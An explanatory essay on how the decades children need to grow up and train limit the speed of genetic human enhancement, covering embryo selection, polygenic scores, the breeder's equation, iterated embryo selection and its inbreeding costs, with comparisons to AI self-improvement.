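# How the time needed to raise and educate children limits the speed of biological human enhancement

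## Generations, maturation and the difference between adding and compounding

Biological human enhancement is the attempt to raise human abilities, such as intelligence or resistance to disease, above the level people would otherwise reach. The most powerful proposals are genetic and involve choosing or altering embryos. A child born this way will need about two decades, often more, before they can help develop the next improvement, and the next generation will need just as long.

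Writers on enhancement care about this wait because it could limit a takeoff, a rise in capability that feeds on itself because each improvement speeds up the next. The idea is better known from discussions of machines, and AI developers can release a new generation of systems within months. People disagree about how much a process that includes a childhood could speed up, and understanding the disagreement takes a little genetics and arithmetic.

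### Embryos, scores and stem cells

Embryo selection is a form of genetic enhancement that parents can already buy. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries and fertilise them in a dish. A couple may get as many as ten embryos, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a blog survey of companies that offer the service. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis that starts from the technology of 2016, puts the median at about five. If the couple want one child, they have to choose among the embryos. Doctors used to pick the one that looked healthiest, and later added tests for severe genetic disorders. Now a laboratory can take a few cells from the part of each embryo that will form the placenta, read their DNA and rank the embryos by predicted traits.

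The ranking relies on a polygenic score. Traits like height and intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects. Researchers compare the genomes of a very large group of adults with their heights or test results, and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a higher or lower value. A genome's score is the sum of these estimates. It can be calculated for an embryo as well as an adult, which makes it useful for ranking embryos, but it leaves out the later effects of upbringing, illness and luck. The first child whose parents had used such a score was born in mid-2020. Genomic Prediction, the company involved, scored embryos only for health; other companies began to offer IQ predictions in 2025.

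Choosing from more embryos increases the expected gain, but with steeply diminishing returns. *How to Make Superbabies*, a February 2025 essay, estimates the gain at about 2 IQ points with two embryos, 6 with ten, 10.5 with a hundred and 11.5 with two hundred. Most couples have far too few eggs to reach the point where the gains level off.

In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) could remove that limit by making gametes (eggs and sperm) from stem cells in the laboratory. Stem cells can keep dividing and can still turn into other kinds of cell, and biologists know how to make them from ordinary skin cells. With IVG, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. IVG would also open the way to iterated embryo selection (IES), in which the laboratory derives gametes from the chosen embryos, crosses those gametes to make new embryos, and repeats the process for many rounds before any child is born.

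### Three periods that run together

People who say that human enhancement is slow because "generations take thirty years" are often thinking of three different delays at once.

The generation interval is the average age of parents at the birth of the offspring that go on to produce the next generation, as defined in *Generation interval*, a chapter on animal breeding from Groen Kennisnet. *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimates a long-run human average of 26.9 years, with fathers at 30.7 and mothers at 23.2. These ages were inferred from present-day genomes, because the mix of new mutations that parents pass on shifts with their age. Parents today are older. *Births in England and Wales* (2026), from the UK's Office for National Statistics, gives a mean age of 31.1 for mothers and 34.0 for fathers in 2025, up from 26.4 and 29.5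 in 1975. The average of the two sexes has thus risen from about 28 to about 32.5 in fifty years, and thirty years is a fair round number for the human generation interval.

Maturation time is the time from birth until a person can do the work the enhancement was meant for, including the years of education. It varies with the work. Many jobs are open to people who leave school at 18, but a first degree typically takes until 21 or 22, and a doctorate until the late twenties. For research on genetics or reproductive biology, 25 to 30 years is a reasonable guess. The generation interval is about as long, more or less by coincidence, which is why the two get confused. But a woman who has a child at 20 and finishes a doctorate at 30 has a generation interval of 20 years and a maturation time of 30.

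The testing lag is the time from a genetic choice until someone can measure its effect in the person who carries it, and it depends on the trait. Birth weight can be measured after nine months and adult height by the late teens. Type 2 diabetes is typically diagnosed at around 45, so directly checking whether selection with a polygenic score reduces it would take half a lifetime. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a formal study of whether the scores work on embryos would take "years to decades". In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* listed the unknown long-term effects on children among its reasons against routine use. The oldest child born after polygenic selection is now six, so nobody selected this way has yet taken an adult intelligence test.

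### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders worked out long ago how such delays bear on the speed of genetic change. Jay Lush, an American animal geneticist, put the rule into its standard form in the 1930s and 1940s. In the version that *The Breeder’s Equation and Selection Response*, a textbook chapter, gives for livestock, the gain per year is

R = (i × r × σ) / L

where

- *i* is the selection intensity: how far the chosen candidates stand above the average candidate, in standard deviations (SD, the usual measure of spread), if the breeder ranks them without error. Choosing the top 5 per cent of a large herd gives 2.06; choosing the top half gives 0.80.
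- *r* is the accuracy: the correlation between the predicted and the true genetic value of a candidate. It runs from 0 (a blind draw) to 1 (perfect knowledge).
- *σ* is the genetic spread: the standard deviation of the true genetic values among the candidates, in the units of the trait.
- *L* is the generation interval in years.

Progress is zero if *i*, *r* or *σ* is zero. Halving *L*, the generation interval, increases progress as much as doubling any one of the other three. The interval is about one year for broiler chickens and about ten for horses. At thirty years, the human interval would be by far the longest of any stock that anyone has tried to breed.

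The testing lag slows genetic gain by lengthening the generation interval, *L*, if the breeder waits for results, or by lowering the accuracy of selection, *r*, if the breeder doesn't. Dairy cattle are the standard example. Breeders used to wait until a bull's daughters gave milk before they used him widely. In the textbook's example, this gives an accuracy of 0.90 and an interval of six years, for a gain of 150 kg of milk per year. Selecting young bulls by their DNA lowers the accuracy to 0.65 but shortens the interval to two and a half years, which raises the gain to 260 kg per year.

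Maturation time is missing from the equation altogether. A cow does not have to understand genetics for her calves to give more milk.

### Ten embryos, worked through

The best-known calculation for humans is in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which estimates how much a couple would gain by implanting the most promising of ten embryos instead of a random one. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples, with a spread of 7.5 IQ points among each couple's embryos, and found an average gain of 11.5 points.

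Anyone can check this by hand. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 SD above the mean, so *i* is 1.54. (Livestock tables give 1.76 for the top tenth, but that is for a large herd, and the best of only ten does a little worse.) The spread of 7.5 is what follows if additive genetic differences account for half of the variance in IQ. The IQ scale has an SD of 15, so the genetic SD in the whole population is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6. Only half of the genetic variance lies between siblings, as The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical blog post on genetics, points out, and 10.6 × √0.5 is 7.5. With perfect prediction, then,

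1.54 × 1 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points per generation,

and dividing by thirty years gives just under 0.4 points per year.

No existing score predicts IQ perfectly. The Infinitesimal takes 14 per cent of the variance in IQ as the most that a score built from today's kind of genetic study could explain within families, and the score it treats as current explained only 4.9 per cent. If the true genetic values account for 50 per cent of the variance, as above, a score that explained 14 per cent would have an accuracy of √(0.14 / 0.50), or 0.53, and the gain would fall to 6 points, or 0.2 per year. By comparison, the same post notes that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Herasight, one of the companies that sell IQ prediction, is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that Herasight's customers gain 6 points from only five embryos, which implies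 an accuracy of about 0.69 on the same assumptions and a gain of 8 points from ten embryos.

| Prediction | Accuracy *r* | IQ points per generation, best of ten | IQ points per year, *L* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 11.5 | 0.38 |
| Herasight's estimate, converted | 0.69 | 8 | 0.27 |
| The Infinitesimal's ceiling | 0.53 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Older score cited by The Infinitesimal | 0.31 | 3.6 | 0.12 |

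The disagreement between the company and the sceptic matters a good deal to a parent deciding whether to pay, but much less for the speed of change over time, because the rate in every row is below half a point a year.

All of these figures are also optimistic. Ten healthy embryos is a high number to expect, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated an expected gain of only 0.4 to 0.7 points after accounting for such losses and using the weak scores available in 2016. Only families who take part would gain anything. In the United States, 2 to 3 per cent of babies come from IVF, so even if all of their parents selected for IQ and gained 6 points, the birth cohort's average would rise by less than a fifth of a point.

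### Adding and compounding

Suppose the selected child in the 6-point family grows up and has children with a partner who was selected the same way, and they again choose the best of ten embryos. Their embryos average 6 points higher than those their own parents chose from, and selection adds another 6, for a total of 12. The third generation reaches 18 points and the fourth 24. If the partner was not selected, only half of the advantage passes on. Selection will gradually reduce the genetic spread, but breeders usually find this effect small over ten or twenty generations.

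These gains are additive, since each generation keeps the earlier gains and adds another of about the same size, so the total grows linearly. The selected people contribute only their genes.

Gains compound only if the size or speed of each step depends on the steps before it. Enhanced people would have to grow up, go into the relevant research, and make the next improvement bigger or earlier than it would otherwise have been. If, to use an invented figure, each generation of enhanced researchers makes the next gain 20 per cent larger, the steps are 6, 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 points. The total after four generations, or about 120 years, is 32 points, compared with 24 from plain adding. At that rate the step size takes just under four rounds to double, which is more than a century if a round lasts thirty years and less than two years if it lasts six months.

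How fast improvements compound depends on the feedback cycle, which is the time from one improvement until the people or systems it produced help to make the next. For humans this can hardly be shorter than a pregnancy plus the maturation time, and it will be longer if the new researchers need some years to find anything. The generation interval could change a great deal without affecting the feedback cycle. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the technique, describes it as fitting several generations of selection into a fraction of one human maturation period. That would greatly reduce *L*, the generation interval in the breeder's equation, but the resulting children would still have to grow up and be educated before they could help to make the next improvement.

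Gains can also accelerate without this kind of compounding, because unenhanced people keep improving the tools. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that the best polygenic score of 2016 would yield about 3 IQ points when selecting from ten embryos. By 2025 Herasight estimated that its own score would yield 6 points from five embryos. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2000 and costs around $100 now. Unenhanced scientists made all of these advances, some of them before the first selected child was born, and they may well raise *i* with laboratory-made eggs and *r* with larger studies. A rise in IQ points per embryo is therefore weak evidence that enhancement has begun to compound. Better evidence would be selected people working in the field and getting results that their colleagues could not have got as soon, but the oldest selected child is in primary school.

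## The view that growing up rules out a rapid biological takeoff

The idea of a takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

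In October 2014 an online reading group was reading *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In its discussion *SRG 4*, one participant replaced "machine" with "person" throughout Good's argument and asked whether it still worked. In this version, an ultraintelligent person would surpass everyone else in every intellectual activity. Because improving people is one of those activities, this person could produce even better people, and ordinary people would soon fall far behind.

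The two versions of the argument have the same logical form, and one reply said that the new one looked good, with the same caveats as the original. But they differ in what it means to "produce" something. A better machine works as soon as an engineer finishes it, while a better embryo has to grow up and train as a geneticist before it can take the next step in the argument.

Two other replies concern this gap. One compared the ultraintelligent person to an ultraintelligent wasp, which might outthink every other wasp and still be unable to build a simple computer. Being the best at something does not guarantee having the means to take the next step, which here include time for a child to grow up. The other reply argued that even someone 3 SD above John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, would lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field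 at once. A research programme would therefore need many such people, and each would have to be educated separately, because a trained geneticist cannot be copied as a trained AI model can.

### Twelve years per round

The plainest statement of the view comes from the comments on *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI. The post compares gene editing to a program rewriting its own source code, and suggests that humans might reach a takeoff before AI does. One objection its author raises is the length of a generation. A self-improving AI should be able to build its successor in weeks or months, while humans need at least twelve years and usually much longer.

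One commenter thought this objection was "by itself conclusive". The commenter accepted that there might be a single great leap if someone worked out how to make dramatically smarter people without trial and error, but argued that repeated self-improvement would take at least 12 years per round, "and that's not fast". A second commenter agreed that maturation time alone ruled out a fast takeoff.

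A third commenter objected that reproduction was irrelevant. They argued that the limit is the time from birth until a person can think better than the previous generation, because the person who thinks of the next improvement doesn't have to be the one who has the next baby. This is correct. An improvement in embryo selection spreads through clinics, so a childless researcher of 30 can affect the children of thousands of strangers. The first commenter replied that they had meant this interval, and that 12 years was an optimistic estimate of it.

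The two agreed that people begin to reason roughly as well as adults at about the age when they can first have children. The third commenter added that people that age have adult cognition but not adult knowledge, and that profound changes to the genome could shift either age. Greater intelligence might even require a longer childhood. Twelve years is therefore best read as a minimum, and training a geneticist today takes 25 years or more.

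### How many rounds fit into a century

A simple model shows what these numbers imply. If the feedback cycle takes T years, then H years contain H/T rounds, and only completed rounds count. If each round makes research faster by a fraction g, then after H years research runs at

(1 + g)^(H/T)

times its original speed. The table uses 20 per cent for g, which is an invented figure.

| Feedback cycle T | Rounds in 50 years | Research speed after 50 years | Rounds in 100 years | Research speed after 100 years |
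|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 4 | 2.1× | 8 | 4.3× |
| 25 years | 2 | 1.4× | 4 | 2.1× |
| 30 years | 1 | 1.2× | 3 | 1.7× |

Research reaches these speeds only at the end of the period and is slower for most of it. With a 25-year cycle, the fourth round finishes only in year 100, so the whole century produces about as much research as 134 years at the old pace. With a 12-year cycle, the figure is about 215 years. Even in the faster case, the speed of research grows by only 1.5 per cent a year. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year becomes seven times as large in a century, and that is not considered explosive growth. If the cycle took one year, the same 20 per cent gain per round would multiply the speed of research by more than 80 million over the century. No real process could sustain that for a hundred rounds, but the effect of shorter cycles helps explain why people who expect a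 takeoff usually expect it from AI.

The model makes optimistic assumptions about the speed of enhancement. It assumes that enhanced researchers make their improvement the day they finish training, and that every parent can use it the next day. It treats the whole research workforce as enhanced as soon as one cohort has grown up, and assumes that later improvements are no harder to find than earlier ones.

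The weak point is g, because nobody knows how much faster enhanced people would do research. For research to become a hundred times faster within a century, each 25-year round would have to more than triple its speed. With 12-year rounds, a 78 per cent increase per round would be enough. Childhood limits the number of rounds but not the gain from each one, so the "single great leap" that the first commenter allowed for is still possible. Its effect on research would appear about 25 years after the first enhanced children were born.

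### Fifty years and slow uptake

Shulman and Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2014 without assuming any feedback. They expected half a century of embryo selection alone to bring "significant (but likely not drastic)" changes, and thought larger changes were possible as gains accumulated over generations.

That period ends in 2064. The first children chosen with the IQ predictions that went on sale in 2025 will turn 25 in about 2051. If they made an improvement straight away, the children who benefited from it would be about twelve by 2064. So only one full feedback cycle fits in the fifty years.

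Uptake may also be slow. The second commenter on LessWrong listed several reasons why the effects of enhancement would spread out over decades, on top of the wait for children to grow up. Each year's births are few compared with a workforce of billions, which already includes many people of extraordinary ability. Most births are unplanned, or the parents have no access to IVF. Parents also tend to avoid risks, so they would adopt a new technique gradually, especially a radical one that might have unforeseen bad side effects.

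A rough calculation supports this view. If people work for 45 years, each year's new workers make up about a forty-fifth of the workforce. If 2.5 per cent of them were conceived through IVF, and all the parents who used IVF had selected embryos for IQ, the selected workers who joined each year would make up about one in 1,800 workers.

This understates the effect on research, though, because research depends heavily on unusually able people. Suppose selection raises average IQ by 6 points and leaves the spread unchanged. Selected people would then be about three and a half times as likely as others to have an IQ above 145. They would make up 2.5 per cent of their cohort but 8 per cent of its members with an IQ above 145. That is still a small minority, but low uptake matters less at the top of the range than for the average.

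Uptake could also rise. Most Americans opposed IVF until the first IVF baby was born, and then most of them came to accept it. Only 28 per cent approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence in 2004, but approval might rise in the same way. The bioethicist Henry Greely predicts that a vast majority of US pregnancies may eventually start with laboratory-made eggs or similar technology, according to the Star Tribune's *The world isn’t ready for what comes after IVF*. The article also warns that Americans sometimes turn against technologies they once embraced. Sceptics of a rapid takeoff could accept Greely's prediction, because it is about what may happen eventually, not soon.

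### Enhancing adults instead

All of this assumes that enhancement begins with an embryo. *The biological intelligence explosion*, an essay that takes the opposite side, describes a scenario in which genetic engineers treat themselves. It suggests that doctors may be able to alter dozens or hundreds of genes safely in an adult within a couple of decades. Researchers could then raise their own intelligence, use it to find better treatments, and take those too. Each cycle would last as long as it takes to develop a treatment and for the brain to respond, without the wait for a child to grow up.

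If altering adults' genes could enhance them, the argument from childhood would fail. But many of the genes involved may act while the brain is developing, so altering them later may achieve little. The essay lists other obstacles: treatments reach only some cells, they can change the wrong genes, and the immune system attacks the viruses that carry them. One reply to the essay accepts that adults might be faster to enhance than embryos, which need about 20 years before they can contribute, but predicts that grown brains will bring complications of their own.

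The same reply raises a different problem for a biological takeoff. At some point, a moderately enhanced person would decide it was easier to build an AI than to push biology further, and the AI could then improve itself at computer speed. A commenter on *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* made the same prediction. If they are right, enhanced people might well help to start a takeoff, though AI developers are already working without them, and most of the takeoff would not be biological.

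### A better cohort every year

Babies are born every year, and unenhanced scientists can give each cohort better enhancements than the last without waiting for any enhanced child to grow up. The H/T model leaves this out because it assumes that nothing improves between one grown-up generation and the next.

Suppose that ordinary science adds 0.3 IQ points each year to the gain available to newly conceived children. Compared with children conceived in year 0, those conceived in year 25 then start 7.5 points higher and those conceived in year 100 start 30 points higher, even if no enhanced person has contributed to the science. These gains take 25 years to reach the workplace because the children have to grow up, but that delay happens only once, and afterward each year's new researchers are 0.3 points ahead of the previous year's.

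Feedback can now be added. Let E(t) be the gain for children conceived in year t. The researchers who finish their training in that year were conceived T years earlier and have the gain that was available then, E(t − T), which is zero for the first T years. If each point of gain makes research faster by a fraction b, then

dE/dt = a × (1 + b × E(t − T))

where *a* is the contribution of ordinary science, 0.3 points a year. The table shows the gain for children conceived in year 100. It compares a 25-year wait with an imaginary world in which people are born fully trained.

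| Effect of 7.5 extra points on research | Gain in year 100, no wait | Gain in year 100, 25-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 points | 30 points |
| 20 per cent faster | 46 points | 37 points |
| Three times as fast | about 11,000 points | 140 points |

No one could have an IQ of 11,000, and a gain of 140 points is far beyond what IQ tests can measure, so the numbers are useful only for comparing the columns. Childhood makes an enormous difference when feedback is strong, because it turns explosive growth into much slower growth. When feedback is weak, childhood reduces the gain over a century by 9 points, and most of the remaining gain comes from ordinary science. In the first fifty years, weak feedback with a 25-year wait adds less than one point.

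The equation also overstates the feedback from enhancement, since it assumes that all researchers have just finished their training and that everyone has been enhanced. The commenters were therefore right that childhood prevents a fast takeoff from embryo selection or editing. Enhancement could still achieve a lot over a longer period. If every family took part, a steady gain of 0.3 points a year would put the average child of year 100 at the level that the top 2 or 3 per cent reach today.

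### Becoming obsolete while growing up

In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that steady improvement from one cohort to the next would make people obsolete. If enhancements get better every year, children conceived in 2035 will have significantly better ones than children conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 will have better ones still. Sparrow expects effective genetic enhancement to require changes to the embryo, so people could not upgrade their enhancements later the way they can replace an old phone. With fast enough progress, a child's enhancements would be out of date by birth.

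Sparrow describes how this would affect people's lives. Parents would never find the right moment to conceive, because waiting another year would always mean better genes for their child. Employers would compete for young workers for "a few short years" and then prefer the next cohort. People would judge one another by the date of their enhancement. Ageing already has some of these effects, but everyone ages in much the same way, and workers with outdated skills can retrain. Sparrow's deepest worry draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who feared that genetic enhancement would blur the line between people and products. Obsolescence would blur that line because it normally happens to things that somebody makes and then improves on.

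The size of the problem depends on the two quantities in the equation, the length of the wait and the yearly rate of improvement. At 0.3 points a year and 25 years of growing up, newly trained researchers are 7.5 points behind the embryos in the clinic. But they compete for jobs with other adults, and a colleague ten years younger would have an advantage of only 3 points. That is less than the usual difference between two tests of the same person, and the older colleague has ten more years of experience. Careers would last only a few years only if enhancement improved about ten times as fast, so that five years made a difference of 15 points.

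Sparrow's critics attack the assumption of rapid progress. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls it an empirical speculation and notes that Sparrow avoids calling it likely. Schaefer also disputes the assumption in the commentary *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*. Another commentary, *Tomorrow's Child* (2019), is subtitled "Unlikely to Be Obsolete". Klincewicz and Frank (2019), in *Genomic Obsolescence*, instead address the philosophical claim and ask what would count as a threat to human nature.

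Sparrow answers the objection about speed by saying that the paper assumes rapid progress for the sake of argument, because otherwise enhancement is unlikely to arrive for several decades and there is no urgent reason to debate it. Sparrow accepts that if progress is slow, obsolescence might feel much like ordinary ageing. This is a fair reply to enthusiasts who promise rapid progress, but it leaves open whether we should expect obsolescence.

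The testing lag is another reason for doubt, and Sparrow mentions it as a significant practical barrier to genetic modification. Children conceived in 2030 would be about four years old in 2035. Anyone who offered parents a better version of the enhancement that year would have to rely on predictions from DNA, because those children would be too young to show whether the earlier version had worked.

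## The view that breeding cycles can move into the laboratory

An embryo has its full set of genes from conception, long before it can think or have children. Iterated embryo selection (IES) would use this to breed one generation of embryos after another in the laboratory. Supporters accept that childhood would take as long as ever, but argue that much genetic change could happen before it starts. Shulman and Bostrom expected fifty years of ordinary embryo selection to have no drastic effect, but thought that gametes made from stem cells could allow "very large changes".

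### How the cycle works

*Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes the procedure from Shulman and Bostrom's paper. Scientists read the DNA of several embryos and select the most promising. They extract stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which take six months or less to mature. They cross the eggs and sperm to make new embryos, then start again. Sparrow's *In vitro eugenics* (2013) describes the same cycle and notes that doctors could implant an embryo from any round in a woman.

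Repeating the cycle achieves more than choosing once from a larger batch of embryos. *Superbabies putting the pieces together* points out that a couple's few IVF embryos will probably not include one with a one-in-a-million score. Even among two hundred embryos, the best would be only about 11 IQ points above the average if prediction accuracy reached 0.53, The Infinitesimal's ceiling.

Now suppose that the laboratory makes only twenty embryos, ten male and ten female, and crosses the best male with the best female. The new embryos average 6 points more than the first batch. They also differ from one another, because eggs and sperm reshuffle the parents' genes, so the laboratory can select again from a higher starting point. Ten rounds use two hundred embryos in all, and the gain is about 42 points. (Crossing brothers with sisters would be a terrible plan for real children, for reasons given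 below, but it keeps the comparison simple.)

Some critics thought that scientists would also need to read the DNA of each egg and sperm without destroying it. Sparrow (2014), in *Reproductive technologies, risk, enhancement, and the value of genetic relatedness*, replied that animal breeders have transformed whole species without knowing what any particular egg or sperm carried. Breeders only had to choose which animals to mate, and IES only requires choosing among embryos.

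### An idea from cattle breeding

Livestock researchers were the first to consider moving breeding cycles into the laboratory. *History of Iterated Embryo Selection* counts at least four independent inventions of the technique and traces its beginnings to a 1989 paper by Betteridge and colleagues. They discussed taking eggs from cattle foetuses, fertilising them with sperm from an elite bull, and repeating the process with the resulting embryos and a different bull. Each cross closes half of the remaining gap between the line and the bulls, so three crosses close seven-eighths of it. But the line could not overtake the bulls, because breeders could not tell which embryos were better than average without letting the calves be born and seeing how they turned out.

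In 1991 Georges and Massey added DNA markers to this plan and called the result "velogenetics". Breeders would collect eggs from calves still in the womb, fertilise them, and use the markers to choose among the offspring. A generation would take three to six months, but each one would still need a pregnant cow. An Iowa State University lecture slide, *MAS + Reproductive Technology*, shows three generations selected by markers, then a fourth in which breeders measure the animals themselves.

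In 1998, Haley and Visscher proposed "whizzogenetics", a version that needed no live cows between generations. Cells grown from fertilised eggs would go through meiosis, the division that produces gametes, in a dish. Breeders would use these gametes for fertilisation, pick the best resulting cultures by their genetic markers, and repeat. They would make an animal only at the end, perhaps by cloning. Haley and Visscher thought breeders could pursue broad goals this way in less than one natural cattle generation, but still expected good measurements of real animals to remain central.

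People outside animal breeding proposed the human version. Carl Shulman named it "iterated embryo selection" in 2009, in the notes to *The Uncertain Future*, a forecasting tool from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shulman described it as a combination of IVF (dating from 1978), genetic testing of embryos (1990), and laboratory-made gametes, which did not yet exist for humans. Sparrow reached the same idea independently and believed the 2013 paper was the first to discuss repeated cycles for reproduction. A commenter on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, a forum post about the paper, pointed out Shulman's earlier text.

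Cattle researchers proposed the technique again in 2018 as "in vitro breeding". Hou and colleagues estimated that a year of it could ideally bring as much progress in dairy cows as 30 to 40 years of conventional breeding. Shortening the generation interval from the six years of traditional dairy breeding to six months would by itself make progress twelve times as fast. The remaining factor of about three would have to come from stricter or more accurate selection.

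### Four to six months a generation

Sparrow's paper contains the most detailed estimate of how long a human round would take. Nobody had a working method for making human gametes in the laboratory, so Sparrow started from how long the same processes take in the body.

| Step | Sparrow's estimate |
|---|---|
| Sperm from stem cells | 35 to 70 days |
| Eggs from stem cells | up to about 6 months |
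| Fertilisation and growth to a blastocyst (an embryo with stem cells to extract) | 7 days |
| Growing enough new stem cells | at least 28 days, or several months for a stable, well-studied line |
| Reading DNA and choosing crosses | mostly during the previous step |

Sparrow concludes that four to six months per generation is plausible. This allows two or three generations a year, or 20 to 30 in a ten-year research programme. The paper compares this with about 13 years, roughly the youngest age at which people can reproduce. Human generations actually take thirty years, so a six-month generation would be sixty times as fast.

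The estimate of four to six months per round is already somewhat optimistic about eggs, because it requires them to mature in about three to five months. A laboratory can make eggs and sperm at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a round takes. If eggs took the full six months, a round would last about seven months, and only 16 rounds could be completed in ten years. If eggs could mature in 35 days, Sparrow's fastest figure for sperm, a round would take 70 days and there would be five a year.

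*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a bolder estimate. It suggests that IES might produce almost arbitrarily large gains in "perhaps a year", and elsewhere describes a programme of about a dozen generations. Fitting a dozen generations into a year would allow about 30 days for each. On Sparrow's figures, making the embryo and growing its stem cells takes 35 days, before work on the gametes begins. At four months per generation, a dozen generations would take four years.

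All these figures assume that a laboratory can reliably make healthy human gametes and that errors in the chemical marks that control genes do not build up from round to round.

### Thirty-one years instead of 270

Ten rounds at six months each take five years. Pregnancy adds nine months, and growing up and training as a researcher add about 25 years. The total is just under 31 years.

The same ten rounds would take far longer if each generation had to grow up and have children. Couples would conceive the tenth selected generation nine generation intervals after the first, or 242 years later at the long-run human average of 26.9 years per interval. That generation would then need almost 26 years to be born, grow up and train, for a total of about 270 years. If parents were as old as they are today, the total would be nearly 320 years.

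| Time per round | Ten rounds of selection | Until the people produced finish their training |
|---|---|---|
| 26.9 years (ordinary descent) | 242 years | 268 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 31 years |
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 29 years |
| Instant | 0 years | 26 years |

Moving the breeding cycles into the laboratory saves almost 240 years. Even if the laboratory could finish all ten cycles in an afternoon, that would save only another five years before the first trained researchers arrived.

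Cattle breeders would have a shorter wait. A cow starts to give milk at about two years old, so the same ten rounds would produce milking cows in less than eight years. Growing up would account for about a quarter of that time, compared with four-fifths for human researchers.

By the same figures, only three complete feedback cycles fit into a century, whether the breeding takes five years or no time at all. But each cycle could bring a much larger gain than choosing once among ten embryos. IES could therefore produce the "single great leap" that a sceptic on LessWrong was willing to allow, but it is poorly suited to a takeoff made up of a rapid series of leaps.

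Unenhanced scientists could continue the laboratory cycles after the first children were on the way. At two rounds a year, they could complete about fifty more before those children finished their training. Sparrow's later worry about obsolescence would then apply especially strongly, since the new researchers would start their careers some fifty rounds behind the latest embryos. The size of their disadvantage would depend on how much the later rounds could still achieve.

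### How the gains shrink

Selection works only where embryos differ, and repeated selection from a small group makes them more alike. Everyone has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. When the parents are related, both copies may come from the same ancestor and be identical. An embryo with two identical copies of a gene passes the same version to all its offspring, so it contributes no differences in that gene for selection to act on.

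Geneticists use F for the share of the genome where this has happened. If the spread among one couple's embryos is 7.5 IQ points at the start, the spread in a later round is about

7.5 × √(1 − F)

where F refers to the embryos that supplied the eggs and sperm. For the children of first cousins, F is a sixteenth, and for the children of a brother and sister it is a quarter. If a laboratory started with one couple and kept crossing brothers with sisters, F would reach 83 per cent in the ninth round. The spread among the tenth round's embryos would be 3.1 points instead of 7.5.

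Using more donors slows the loss of variation. In a group of N parents who mate at random, about 1/(2N) of the remaining variation disappears in each round, which is 5 per cent for ten parents and 1 per cent for fifty. The next table applies these rates to a laboratory that selects each parent as the best of ten siblings, with an accuracy of 0.53.

| Donors at the start | IQ points gained in round 1 | IQ points gained in round 10 | Total after ten rounds |
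|---|---|---|---|
| One couple | 6 | 2.5 | 42 |
| 10 | 6 | 4.9 | 55 |
| 50 | 6 | 5.8 | 59 |

A gain of 55 points would put the average child of the line at a level that about one person in 8,000 reaches today. This assumes that the accuracy stays at 0.53, which is doubtful without adults to check the predictions against. The variants that a score rates most highly would also become universal first, so embryos would differ less and less in their scores.

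A laboratory could speed up the early rounds by taking most of its parents from the best families, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* warns that the faster the selection, the more useful variants the line loses by chance. IES also cannot create variants that none of the donors had. With ten donors and random mating, only about 5 per cent of the original variation would remain after sixty rounds, roughly the number the laboratory would have completed by the time its first children finished their training. The line would therefore run short of variation before any enhanced researcher could work on it.

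### Inbreeding and parenthood

Inbreeding also raises the risk of genetic disease. Most of us carry some faulty genes that do little harm because the other copy works. An inbred child is more likely to inherit two faulty copies of the same gene. Shulman and Bostrom concede that IES would need either a large supply of donors or a lot of selection to remove these harmful variants, and selection used to avoid disease can't be used to raise intelligence.

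Sparrow suggests bringing in new stem-cell lines whenever inbreeding becomes a concern, for example lines made from the skin cells of people with desirable traits. Scientists could also freeze embryos and cross later generations with earlier ones. Both methods restore variation but lose some of the gain from earlier selection. If a line has gained 40 points and the laboratory crosses it with a new donor of average genetic merit, the offspring keep only 20 of those points.

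Using many donors also creates a problem for parents. With ten donors, each contributes on average a tenth of the child's genes, slightly less than first cousins share. The children would be more closely related to one another than to the people raising them, and Shulman and Bostrom expected this to make IES less appealing. A couple could ask the laboratory to cross the final embryos with their own cells. Crossing with one parent would halve the gain, and then crossing with the other would halve it again, so a gain of 55 points would shrink to 14, not counting the selection in those last two rounds.

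This could limit how many people ever use IES. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* guesses that a programme would cost between $1 million and $100 million, far too much for most couples. Shulman and Bostrom suggest spreading the cost over many enhanced children. A $100 million programme that produced a thousand children would cost $100,000 per child. But two commentators on Sparrow's paper, Siegel and Mertes, thought few parents would want a child who was not genetically theirs, and Sparrow agreed that most people care more about having their own child than about having the best child possible.

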